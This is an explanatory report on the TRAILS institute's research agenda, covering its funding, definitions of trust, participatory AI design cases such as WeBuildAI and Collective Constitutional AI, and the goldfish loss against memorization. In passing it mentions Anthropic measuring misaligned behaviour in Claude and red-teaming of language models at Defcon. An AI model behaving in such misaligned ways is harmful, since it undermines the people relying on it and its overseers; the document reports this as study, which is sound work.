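# The TRAILS institute's research agenda on participatory and trustworthy AI

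## What TRAILS is, what it means by trust, and how its aims differ from technical alignment

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) is a research consortium of four American universities. Its members study what leads people to trust AI systems, when that trust is deserved, and how the public can help design and govern these systems. The University of Maryland leads the consortium, with George Washington University (GW), Morgan State University and Cornell University as partners. Two federal agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), fund it. The director is Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist at Maryland who works on natural language processing.

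### Funding, partners and the four thrusts

The institute began on May 4, 2023 with a $20 million award, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023). It was one of seven new AI institutes that shared $140 million that year. The award, number 2229885, runs from June 2023 to the end of May 2028, and the government commits the money in steps. HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a commercial copy of federal spending data, shows that the amount committed rose from an initial $2.25 million to $17,190,049 by September 2025. The UMD College of Information's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)* gives a much lower figure, $7,626,273 to date. HigherGov lists exactly that sum under a single NSF account, so the lower figure probably leaves out part of the award.

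NIST contributes staff time as well as money. Its officials work with the researchers on measures, benchmarks, test beds and certification methods. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director at the time, said in the agency's announcement that the ability to measure an AI system's trustworthiness and its effects on people was limited, which gave NIST its own reason to join.

TRAILS distributes some of its award as small seed grants, which let teams from several disciplines try an idea and then look for outside money. The first round came in January 2024. A second round later that year gave five projects $685,000, according to Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech*. The third, which TRAILS (2025) announced on July 22, 2025, gave seven projects just over $750,000, and the fourth gave five projects just over $515,000 in August 2026, according to Ventsias (2026). The last three rounds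 total about $1.95 million for 17 projects, roughly a tenth of the award. By March 2026, more than 100 researchers were taking part in the institute, GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* (2026) reported.

TRAILS divides its research into four lines, which it calls thrusts:

- Participatory design, under Katie Shilton, an ethics and technology researcher at Maryland, brings people from outside the development team into the making of AI systems.
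- Methods and metrics, under the Maryland computer scientist Tom Goldstein, develops algorithms and measurements that reflect what those people value and that help them see how a system behaves.
- Sense-making, under David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at GW and the institute's deputy director, tests how people interpret AI systems and what leads them to an appropriate level of trust.
- Participatory governance, under Susan Ariel Aaronson, who studies international data governance at GW, asks how policymakers can encourage participation and accountability.

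The launch announcement and TRAILS's *Research*, an undated page on the GW site, list the same four leads. Virginia Byrne of Morgan State runs education projects that span the four leads' areas, and Valerie Reyna, a psychologist at Cornell, studies how people interpret their use of AI.

The original award abstract uses other names for the thrusts (social values, technical design, socio-technical perceptions, governance). It also includes a commitment, missing from the short descriptions, to have ethnographers study TRAILS itself and its partner organizations and record how technical choices affect governance. This is an unusual commitment for a research institute, and a useful one, because an institute that asks developers to be open about their decisions should be open about its own.

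### Trust, trustworthiness and the gap between them

By Daumé's definition, people need trust only when something bad could happen to them. In an interview from around the end of 2023, Roadmap's *Hal Daumé III is a Language Person*, he described trust as, roughly, being willing to turn something over to someone else when there is a real risk to oneself. For example, a driver who follows Google Maps trusts it not to send the car into a river.

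Trust in this sense is a person's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness is how safe, reliable and acceptable the system actually is. Trust is appropriate when it matches the system's trustworthiness, but the two can easily differ because users see fluent sentences on a screen and not an error rate. Daumé described two kinds of mismatch at the launch. People often "overtrust" AI systems to do things the systems cannot do at all, and may hand over their own power to systems that do not serve their interests. They also "undertrust" systems, and so avoid tools that could have helped them.

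People can make either error with a medical chatbot. A man with chest pain overtrusts it if he believes a confident but wrong reply that he has indigestion and stays home. A woman undertrusts it if she ignores a correct warning to see a doctor today because it came from a computer. It is hard to tell from attitudes alone which error is more common. MIT AgeLab's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* cites an experiment in which many respondents rated AI-written medical answers as at least as trustworthy as physicians' answers. This is overtrust only if the AI's answers were worse. To measure appropriate trust, researchers have to measure, on the same task, both how much people trust the system and how well it performs.

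Daumé told Roadmap that trust also depends on what surrounds the technology. He lets an 18-wheeler pass him on the highway without knowing the driver, because there are licenses, insurance, construction rules and a phone number on the back of the truck. At the institute's conference in March 2026, he quoted a five-year-old who explained "trusted" as meaning that something "is there to help me." He concluded that a trustworthy system should benefit the people who use it or are affected by it. By that standard, reliability is not enough, because software that screens tenants for landlords could predict missed rent very accurately and still give the tenants no reason to trust it.

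TRAILS is less careful in describing its aims than in its definitions. It describes its mission as research that "over time will increase trust in AI", and according to the award abstract, a lack of trustworthiness will slow adoption. But more trust is an improvement only where people trust a system too little. If a system is bad, a TRAILS project should lower trust in it and lead a school or a hospital to decline to buy it. The abstract leaves room for this outcome because it also includes helping communities make "informed choices" about adoption. A reader can judge the institute by checking whether each study aimed to raise trust or to make it more accurate.

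### The central claim, and a change in wording

TRAILS observes that many organizations want AI systems that people see as accountable, responsible and unbiased. It differs from other work on trustworthy AI because its researchers believe there is "no trust or accountability in AI systems without participation of diverse stakeholders".

Taken literally, the half about trust is false. As the institute's own account of overtrust shows, millions of people rely on chatbots they had no part in designing, and some rely on them too much. The institute can defend a claim about trust that people have good grounds for, and Daumé's interview contains two separate arguments for it. The first is that participation makes the system better by supplying information its developers lack. He described OpenAI in 2023 as a couple of hundred demographically similar people making decisions about norms for everybody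 else, and such a group will not know what other people find unacceptable. The second is that people are very unlikely to trust things they have no say in, so participation makes them more willing to rely on the system, whether or not it has improved. Participation could improve a system without increasing trust in it. It could also increase trust without improving the system, which would be a kind of manipulation. A study that reports higher trust after a workshop has not shown which of the two effects was responsible. The evidence on the link between participatory and trustworthy AI includes Magaña and Shilton's review of 95 projects around the world, which *Voices in the Loop* (2026) describes as closely related to its own atlas of such projects.

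TRAILS's published descriptions of who should participate have changed. At its launch in 2023, TRAILS promised an AI practice driven by ethics, human rights and input from communities "whose voices have previously been marginalized," and its strategy included centering those voices. The later mission text on the GW site refers to input from communities, without that qualification, and to equal opportunities for "all Americans to shape and benefit from AI." The description of the participatory design thrust changed in the same way, from serving diverse groups, "particularly those that have been previously marginalized," in the Maryland version of TRAILS's *Research* to serving "a broader range of stakeholders" and all Americans in the GW version.

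The wording changed gradually and unevenly. The seed-grant announcement of July 2025 already describes the mission without the word "marginalized" and adds innovation and competitiveness, but the older sentence was still on the GW site's TRAILS "About" page in January 2026 and on the Maryland site in February. In April 2025, NSF updated its guidance on broadening participation in science. According to UC Davis's summary for grant applicants, investigators who pursue that goal must keep outreach and participatory activities open to "all Americans", the same phrase that appears in TRAILS's new wording. TRAILS has given no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether the guidance prompted it.

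The two wordings would lead to different research designs. A team that centers marginalized communities looks for the people a system is most likely to hurt and gives their views extra weight, whereas a team that serves all Americans might reasonably draw a representative sample, in which a group that makes up one percent of the population would supply about ten of every thousand participants. Both that sample and the phrase "all Americans" leave out people in other countries, whom American AI systems also affect.

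### Four differences from technical alignment

Technical alignment is research on making an AI system reliably pursue the goals or follow the rules intended for it. TRAILS does not define itself against this field, so the comparison here is not the institute's own. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient statement of the alignment side. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published it in January 2026 to set out its intentions for Claude's values and behavior, and uses it in training.

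The clearest difference is who sets the target. Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution, with comments from external reviewers and contributions from several Claude models. TRAILS wants affected communities, including people who never use the system, to set the target at least in part.

TRAILS therefore defines failure differently from alignment research, in which a model fails when it departs from what its developers intended. For example, Claude's constitution directs it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, so Claude would be misaligned if it helped. By the standards of TRAILS, a system can do exactly what its developers intended and still fail because it harms people who were never consulted, or because its users rely on it for things it cannot do.

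TRAILS and technical alignment therefore tend to measure different things. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes how it intends its models to behave in a document called the Model Spec. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports early results from scoring model output on how well it adheres to those principles across a broad range of scenarios. TRAILS more often measures people, and its award abstract describes plans for psychometric techniques and experiments on how people perceive and interpret AI. The two approaches overlap in Goldstein's thrust, which works on the robustness of algorithms and would fit in an alignment group.

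TRAILS and the laboratories also differ in which systems they address and over what time frame. The TRAILS award lists social media platforms and autonomous systems as its areas of application, and the seed projects deal with schools, disasters, drones and local government. The laboratories write about general-purpose models and more capable future ones. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI is used and how its behavior is shaped.

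"I definitely don't subscribe to the existential risk camp," Daumé, the institute's director, told Roadmap. He argued that AI systems were already harming people and said he saw no evidence that any was close to turning on humanity, since engineers could barely get a robot arm to pick up a plate. He was worried about a bad person using AI. He did concede to the existential risk camp that it is difficult to convey shared expectations to a machine, and he called this difficulty "the alignment problem". For example, an image generator given a five-word request has to fill in many details that nobody specified, including social norms about what should not be in the picture.

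Those remarks are three years old, and the robot arm was never strong evidence about software. Anthropic now measures rates of misaligned behavior in Claude. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports that these rates fell markedly on several internal evaluations when the model could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Researchers can therefore observe misalignment in present systems, so the old division between present and speculative harms no longer describes the two fields well, though this doesn't show that Daumé was wrong about catastrophe.

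Each field has a serious objection to the other. The objection to alignment is that a method for making a model follow a set of values does not settle whose values those should be. Abiri (2026), a law professor, raises this objection to Anthropic's constitution in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Abiri praises the document's seriousness and openness but argues that publishing rules does not make those who wrote them accountable to the people who live under them. Claude operates in dozens of countries, but a team in San Francisco determined its values. Better alignment techniques would not answer this objection and, if anything, would make it more pressing, because a company's choices would then take effect more reliably.

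The objection to participation is that choosing how a model should behave doesn't make it behave that way. A thousand citizens can agree that a chatbot should admit when it is unsure, but someone must still turn that agreement into a training signal and establish that the trained model will admit uncertainty even in situations nobody tested.

### Collective Constitutional AI

One experiment faced both objections. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into technology, ran it in 2023; it was not a TRAILS project. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model fine-tuned on principles the public supplied. They built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares pairs of answers against written principles ("Choose the response that is more...")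 and learns to prefer those that fit.

The team recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. Race was not included because the survey company did not track it. The team screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and demands that this kind of training could not meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity.

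To choose among them, the researchers first sorted the voters into opinion groups by their voting patterns, and found two. They then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The score for statement *s* is the product of the estimated shares of each group that agree with it. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree, the score is 0.72, which narrowly misses the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers had no principled reason for that cutoff. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95.

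*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is a little unfair because the formula lets a small group lower the score of a statement it strongly rejects. But this only protects people whom the algorithm identifies as a group. With two groups for the whole United States, a community of a few dozen participants with distinct concerns is averaged into one or the other. Those are often the people the 2023 version of the TRAILS mission was aimed at.

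Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one "Public" and one "Standard". The two documents shared roughly half their concepts, by their count. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior to aim for than bad behavior to avoid. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge (72.3 against 72.4 percent) and school mathematics (85.6 against 85.2). The Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the Standard model declined to answer.

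When the researchers compared the models' answers with American opinion polls, the Public model resembled the public less, by two to three percentage points, for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give political opinions more often. People who want an impartial chatbot do not want it to repeat their own views, so resemblance to opinion polls is a poor test of whether a model has respected the public's wishes.

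The researchers say they could not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution, and they offer the differences in behavior as indirect evidence. *C3AI* (2025) also noted that how far a model trained in this way follows any specific principle had yet to be investigated. The participants had no say in what should happen when two principles conflict. The researchers put the principles side by side and left the trade-offs to the model. The experiment therefore gave a partial answer to whose values count, by using a sample of Americans in place of a company's staff, but left mostly open whether the model follows those values.

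The laboratories have continued to consult the public, but on terms the laboratories control. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported on about 1,000 people in 19 countries who ranked four possible replies to each of a set of sensitive prompts. OpenAI had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and the two rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and set some aside after an internal review. It did not check with the participants that the final wording matched what they had meant. The 80 percent figure is also somewhat uncertain, because it depends on how one model interprets a document that OpenAI itself calls underspecified.

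Anthropic did not repeat its experiment for the constitution of January 2026. Abiri points out that the 79-page text does not mention the public process, and he thinks it incorporates none of the lessons from it, although the company's own researchers had shown such a process was feasible. Since then Anthropic has held conversations with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and it plans others with lawyers, psychologists and civic institutions. It hopes these "might inform" the constitution and the values it trains into Claude, but Anthropic decides what to do with the advice.

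## How to involve affected people in designing an AI system

Like Anthropic and OpenAI, any team that consults affected people about an AI system has to choose how much control to keep. Before planning any workshops, the team should settle which decisions participants will make and which they will only comment on.

### How much power to share

One of the scales that researchers cite most often for this comes from city planning. Sherry Arnstein, a former federal adviser on citizen participation, set it out in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), using examples from urban renewal and anti-poverty programs. She ranked eight kinds of involvement by how much power residents had over the result. Suppose a city wants software that ranks applicants for public housing. From the bottom of the ladder up, it could do the following:

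- Manipulation and therapy (rungs 1 and 2) are not participation at all. The city puts tenants on a committee to collect their signatures, or holds sessions on how to be a better tenant.
- Informing, consultation and placation (rungs 3 to 5) are what Arnstein called tokenism. The city explains the software to tenants, surveys them about it, or gives a few of them seats on an advisory board, and officials still decide.
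- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control (rungs 6 to 8) give people actual power. Tenants negotiate the ranking rules with officials, hold most of the seats on the board that approves the rules, or run the system themselves.

Anthropic's experiment with a publicly written constitution belongs on the placation rung because participants proposed principles and others decided what to do with them.

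Researchers use the term "participation washing" when an organization stages participation for appearance and gives the participants no influence. The practice is much older than the term. At a meeting in New Haven in the 1960s, an official told residents that their presence was an example of participation in planning, then asked for a show of hands on whether they wanted a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favors motherhood. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warned of participation washing in AI and distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. As *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) summarizes these categories, work includes supplying the data on which a company trains its model, without consent or pay; consultation includes one-off focus groups; and justice requires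 a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide whether and how to build the model.

Arnstein thought, though, that informing and consulting people could be legitimate first steps, even though she put them low on the ladder. In one of her examples, consultation worked. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that these shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare check. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein admitted that the ladder treats residents as one bloc. In the housing example, current tenants and families on the waiting list might want opposite rules, and giving "the community" more power doesn't settle which group should get it.

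### What participants can do at each step

Arnstein's ladder ranks how much power people have, but a development team also needs to know where in an AI project people could use that power. Magaña and Shilton (2025), in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, identified these points from existing projects. They searched Google Scholar, Google and YouTube, using English and Spanish keywords, for material published from 2017 to 2024, and kept projects that had involved people outside the core research team. They stopped when further searches found no new regions, methods or theories. Their 95 projects are therefore a collection of varied examples, and the percentages describe that collection, not the whole field. North America and Europe supplied 52 percent of the projects. The most common methods were workshops and working groups (14 percent) and interviews (12 percent), which both come from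 older kinds of community research.

Magaña and Shilton matched the methods used in 57 projects, those described in enough detail, to the steps of the AI lifecycle. They call a step that developers and outside participants carry out together a "shared task". They then describe how each shared task could increase participants' trust, mainly by giving them knowledge, and how it could make the system more trustworthy.

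| Shared task | What participants do | What it adds to their trust: they learn... | What it adds to trustworthiness: developers get... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Describe their needs and values | why the team chose this problem for automation | a problem that suits the setting |
| Choosing data and indicators | Judge which facts should count | why the team uses these data | indicators that fit local conditions |
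| Collecting and labeling data | Contribute or label examples | what the data include, exclude or lack | warning of bias and unacceptable uses |
| Selecting, training and improving the model | Set weights, compare models, check predictions | what the model optimizes | a model tuned to the setting |
| Writing prompts | Try out instructions to a language model | how prompts change the output | standard, safer ways to use the model |
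| Designing the interface | Help design screens and explanations | what an output does and does not represent | a display that people can interpret |
| Auditing | Look for errors and harmful output | how often and in what ways the system fails | reports of unacceptable output |
| Deciding on adoption | Help decide whether and how to use the system | its risks, its performance and its effect on the organization | (Magaña and Shilton list nothing here) |

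Most of these rows are based on real cases. First responders labeled social media posts about Hurricane Dorian and then checked a classifier's accuracy as it ran. In a hospital project, clinicians compared a model's output with known cases of sepsis so that the developers could tune it, and nurses helped design the interface. At the Defcon security conference in 2023, security experts and invited members of the public tried to make large language models fail. The row on prompts is more of a proposal, because Magaña and Shilton found a gap in the literature on that topic.

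The empty cell for adoption is odd, since a hospital that lets its nurses reject an unsafe tool protects patients even if the tool itself doesn't improve. Involving people in choosing the problem may matter even more, because that is the only stage at which they can decide against building a system before much work has gone into it.

The trust column lists things people learn, and what they learn can lower their trust. For example, a volunteer who spends a day making a chatbot invent legal cases will probably trust it less, with good reason. Magaña and Shilton inferred what each task could contribute from project descriptions, and did not measure anyone's trust before and after a project.

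They also caution that participation alone is an inefficient way to build trust, because participants gain trust directly but the wider public may gain it only indirectly. If ten residents help choose the indicators for a benefits system, they will understand those indicators, but the thousands who apply for benefits will know at most that a workshop took place. They also call the relationship between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven". Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, likewise see limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI. In *What Is Participatory Design in AI?* (2026), a short piece from UMIACS, a Maryland computing institute, Shilton says that nobody can control whether people trust AI, but developers can control whether it is trustworthy, and Shilton thinks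 participation is important for that.

*Voices in the Loop*, Rashid Mushkani's atlas of 131 projects, records participation at problem formulation in 85 projects, governance in 72 and evaluation in 57, but at model training in only 16 and model development in 9. (One project can count at several stages.) The atlas includes the 95 projects that Magaña and Shilton collected, so it is not independent confirmation of their findings. Both collections also depend on what organizations have published, so they would miss a community group that helped tune a model but never wrote about it. Even so, the gap between 85 and 9 is large, and it matters because model development is where a team decides how to express a goal such as fairness to poorer neighborhoods as a number.

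### WeBuildAI: choosing who gets donated food

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors. When a donor calls, a dispatcher picks a recipient organization, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations and often chose whichever recipient was convenient, so 20 percent of the recipient organizations got 70 percent of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but its staff were unsure how to weigh need against driving distance.

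In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had the people involved settle that question. Over a year, they worked with three staff members, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers (counting a couple who answered together as one) and six donors. *WeBuildAI* was not a TRAILS project, although Magaña and Shilton include it among their 95.

Each participant began with 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, the poverty rate of the neighborhood and the number of weeks since the last donation. From these choices a program learned a scoring rule for each participant:

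$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_i^{\top} x$$

Here *x* lists the values of the factors for a possible match, $\beta_i$ lists the weights that participant *i* seems to give them, and $\mu_i(x)$ is the resulting score. The method assumes that a person's judgment of each option varies randomly around its score, so the person usually picks the option with the higher score. The program finds the weights that best fit the person's choices. If someone keeps choosing the poorer neighborhood despite a longer drive, the weight on poverty rises relative to the weight on travel time.

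Participants could also write their own rule by giving points to each factor. The 15 who completed all the sessions compared their rule with their learned model without knowing which was which, and ten said the learned model represented them better. On 50 new choices, the learned models predicted participants' answers about 83 percent of the time on average, and the handwritten rules about 78 percent. One participant from a recipient organization kept his handwritten rule although the learned model was more accurate (90 percent against 76), because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

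How the researchers asked also affected the answers they got. One staff member stressed travel time when choosing between pairs, which reminded her of daily operations, but favored poor neighborhoods when writing a rule. Neither answer is clearly her real view, and a team that used only one method would miss the difference.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With *m* options, a first choice earns *m* − 1 points, a second choice *m* − 2, and the last choice none. All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average they gave the staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organizations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11.

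A hypothetical example shows how much these rules matter. Suppose all the models within each group agree, and there are three pantries: Near, in a well-off area; Far, in a poor one; and Middle, in between.

| Group | Votes | Ranking | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Near, Middle, Far | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organizations | 24 | Far, Middle, Near | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | Middle, Far, Near | 0 | 38 | 19 |
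| Donors | 11 | Far, Near, Middle | 11 | 0 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | | 103 | 108 | 89 |

Middle wins, though only the volunteers put it first. If only first choices counted, Near would win with 46 votes. If the four groups had equal votes in the Borda count, Far would win. The same opinions can produce three different winners, so whoever picks the voting rule has a good deal of power. In this study the researchers picked the Borda count and the participants set the weights. Three staff members shared 46 votes and eight people from recipient organizations shared 24, so each staff member had about five times as many votes as each of the eight. Participants said they did this because staff know the whole operation, but staff habits had also produced the lopsided distribution that the algorithm was supposed to fix.

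Lee and colleagues tested the combined algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations. The algorithm scored 42 on the Gini index and the dispatchers 68, where 0 means every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets everything. The half of the organizations that received the fewest donations got about 20 percent of the total, up from 5 percent. The algorithm also served poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6 percent instead of 18.3, and shortened the median trip from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

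The algorithm did well, but these results show little about whether participation helped. The researchers compared it with the dispatchers and with random choice, but not with an algorithm that engineers had written alone to favor poorer areas, which might have done just as well. The test was also a simulation, so it didn't show whether volunteers would accept the drives or pantries would take the food.

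The evidence on trust comes from interviews, in which all the participants said that the organization's openness and its inclusion of several groups made them see the algorithm as fairer and trust it more. However, one volunteer trusted the nonprofit less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, though she still trusted the algorithm. One donor thought the algorithm was fair because he had got to know and trust the researchers. People who never met the researchers can't develop trust this way, which is the problem of transfer that Magaña and Shilton describe.

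Participation also had an unplanned benefit, because staff discovered that they disagreed about which organizations to favor and that some volunteers minded long drives less than staff had assumed.

### Pay, representation and scale

Critics object that participation often amounts to unpaid labor. In Arnstein's account, one woman complained that the interviewer earned $3 an hour while her own washing went undone, and some neighborhoods demanded a fee for research interviews. Sloane and colleagues want designers to recognize participation as work. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, add that projects should consider who ought to benefit most from participation. Lee and colleagues paid participants $10 an hour. Decent pay answers the complaint about labor but doesn't give people influence. A company can, for example, pay someone to label ten thousand images without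 giving that person any say over what the model is for.

Representation is harder to fix. All but one of the WeBuildAI participants were white, and none took part as someone who eats the donated food. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually do not know how the food reaches them, that the nonprofit had no contact details for them, and that pantry staff could speak for them. The missing contact details were a real obstacle, but the other two reasons are weak. Someone who depends on a pantry can tell whether it runs out of food on Thursdays without knowing how the food is dispatched. The researchers planned to recruit more minority participants and to include the pantries' clients in later work.

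The third difficulty is scale. Sloane and colleagues argue that participatory design depends on a particular place and its people, whereas the AI industry wants products that work everywhere. WeBuildAI had eight factors that a person could understand and a few hundred recipient organizations. Lee and colleagues say that models with hundreds of features would need new techniques. A large language model has billions of parameters and no fixed list of people it affects. The best response is to move participation to the places where a particular community encounters a general-purpose model. A school district can ask parents and teachers to test a tutoring chatbot, write its instructions and decide whether to buy it. The STELA process asks particular communities what norms language models should follow. This is worth doing, but the company that built the underlying model still controls how it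 is trained.

### How to tell influence from show

A reader learns little from the label "participatory" because practice varies widely and lacks shared principles, as Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. Mushkani proposes that any project using the label record at least the stage at which people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions they influenced, and how their input became a decision. WeBuildAI does well by this standard because anyone can trace a participant's choices through the weights and the vote to a recommendation. Press releases about "listening sessions" usually omit which decisions the participants influenced.

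Attendance figures are weak evidence that participants influenced a project. Saxena and colleagues cite a Boston project that measured influence by documenting how its plans changed after public input. Even a list of changes can mislead if it includes only minor ones, such as new button colors and friendlier wording. Better evidence includes changes that required the developer to give something up, such as dropping a feature, delaying a launch or canceling a purchase, and a published list of the requests the developer refused, with reasons.

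Timing is another sign, because people who first see a system a month before launch can do little about its purpose. It also matters whether participants have their own technical advice. At a planning meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, Black residents objected that a neighborhood plan put four small playgrounds in the white district and two in the Black one. An official answered with a long explanation of costs per square foot, which most of the residents did not understand, and they approved the plan. Observers from a federal agency could see that fairer options existed. An AI developer can give such an answer even more easily, so participants need someone on their side who can check it.

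Readers will be able to apply these tests to a new TRAILS project. In August 2026, TRAILS funded Robin Butler and Vishnu Kumar of Morgan State, with Hassanatu Blake of Maryland, to develop a four-course certificate program on using AI responsibly in public health. Students will work out the content of the courses with their teachers and people who work in the field, and the team will study how this affects the students' understanding of AI and their trust in it. Although the students are shaping courses about AI rather than an AI system, the same question of power applies. If they want to cut a module that the faculty consider essential, the team should report who made the decision.

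## How to build more trustworthy systems and test how people understand them

Once affected people have said what they want from an AI system, researchers have to build it and test whether its users can tell when to rely on it. At TRAILS, Tom Goldstein's research thrust on methods and metrics develops the systems, and David Broniatowski's thrust on sense-making, with Valerie Reyna, studies how people understand them.

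### The goldfish loss

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, which can reveal private information or infringe copyright. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a change to training that makes this repetition much rarer. Goldstein co-wrote the paper, which credits the TRAILS award along with several other funders.

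A language model learns by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The training program calculates a "loss", which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability, and then adjusts the model to reduce it. The goldfish loss ignores some of the tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goldfish}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

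$x_i$ is the token at position *i* in a text of *L* tokens, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and *P* is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that token. The mask $G_i$ is 1 if the token counts and 0 otherwise, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens that count. The researchers usually exclude about one token in four.

Suppose the training text is "the old dog slept" and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The ordinary loss averages the negative logarithms of all four, which comes to 1.38. If the mask leaves out "slept", the goldfish loss averages the other three, which comes to 1.07. Training then makes "the", "old" and "dog" more likely but doesn't train the model to predict "slept". If the model later starts to reproduce the sentence, it has to predict the last word without having learned it from this example.

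Even a small chance of guessing each token wrong can make an error likely over a long passage. In an illustration by Hans and colleagues, a model that has memorized a text gives each correct next token a probability of 0.999, so it reproduces 256 tokens perfectly 77 percent of the time. If a third of the tokens didn't count in training, and the model guesses each of those correctly with probability 0.95, it succeeds only about 1 percent of the time. For a passage of 16 tokens, the success rate falls much less, from 98 percent to 75 percent.

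Popular passages appear on many web pages, and if the gaps fell on different words each time, the model would eventually learn every word. The researchers therefore use a hash function, a fixed rule that turns text into a number, to determine from the 13 preceding tokens whether the next one counts, so identical passages get identical gaps. Using too few preceding tokens would damage the model's ordinary knowledge. With seven, for example, the model might never learn that "Power" completes the name of the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power.

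To make memorization as likely as possible, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters 100 times on 100 Wikipedia articles. With ordinary training it memorized 84 of them word for word, and with the goldfish loss it memorized none. In a more realistic test, they mixed 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times, into the 20 billion tokens used to train a smaller model. When one token in three or four was excluded from the loss, the model reproduced those passages little better than a model that had never seen them. Its benchmark scores showed no systematic drop. The method does require more training. If one token in four is excluded, a developer has to process 26.7 billion tokens for 20 billion to count toward the loss.

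Later work has tried the method on larger models and reduced the extra training text it requires. *Democratizing AI* (2025), which also credits the TRAILS award, applied it to models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, and copying fell to about the level for text left out of the experiment's training. Copying rose slightly in the largest model, probably because that model had already memorized Wikipedia. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) ignored only 2 percent of tokens, a rate at which a developer needs about 2 percent more text instead of a third more. On a measure of overlap with the original, where 1 is a perfect copy, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters scored above 0.95 for most passages after 128 exposures, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open language models trained with the same 2 percent rate and reports no loss of performance.

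The method works less well on texts that exist in many slightly different versions, because the gaps in one version may not match those in another. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found this kind of leakage in a model retrained without any exact copies of 1,000 sequences it had previously memorized. The retrained model could still complete a significant fraction of them word for word.

### Who chose the problem

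TRAILS promises methods that "reflect the values and interests of relevant stakeholders". Hans and colleagues do not describe consulting writers, patients or anyone else outside the research team about which problem to solve or how to measure success. They chose to track long verbatim copying, which is a sensible measure for copyright but a weaker one for privacy.

A phone number might take up four tokens. If the goldfish loss skips one token in four, there is still about a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) that it skips none of the number's tokens. At the lower rate of 2 percent, the chance is 92 percent. The goldfish loss also leaves a model's ability to learn facts largely intact. On one question-answering benchmark, adding Wikipedia to the training data helped goldfish models as much as ordinary ones. This makes the models more useful, but a patient whose diagnosis is in the training data wants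 the model to forget the diagnosis itself as well as the wording.

Writers might have raised a different concern, since many object to companies training on their books without asking or paying. The goldfish loss would let a company keep doing so while removing the most obvious evidence, a copied page. Hans and colleagues saw the risk of misuse and said they hoped the method would help with copyright compliance instead. Some evidence survives, because someone who already has a text can often tell whether a goldfish model trained on it. The better of two tests the researchers tried identified more than 60 percent of training texts while wrongly flagging one in a thousand others. This is a leak for the patient, but a novelist preparing a lawsuit might welcome it. Engineers can't settle that conflict by improving the loss function, and TRAILS says affected people should have a say in questions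 of this sort.

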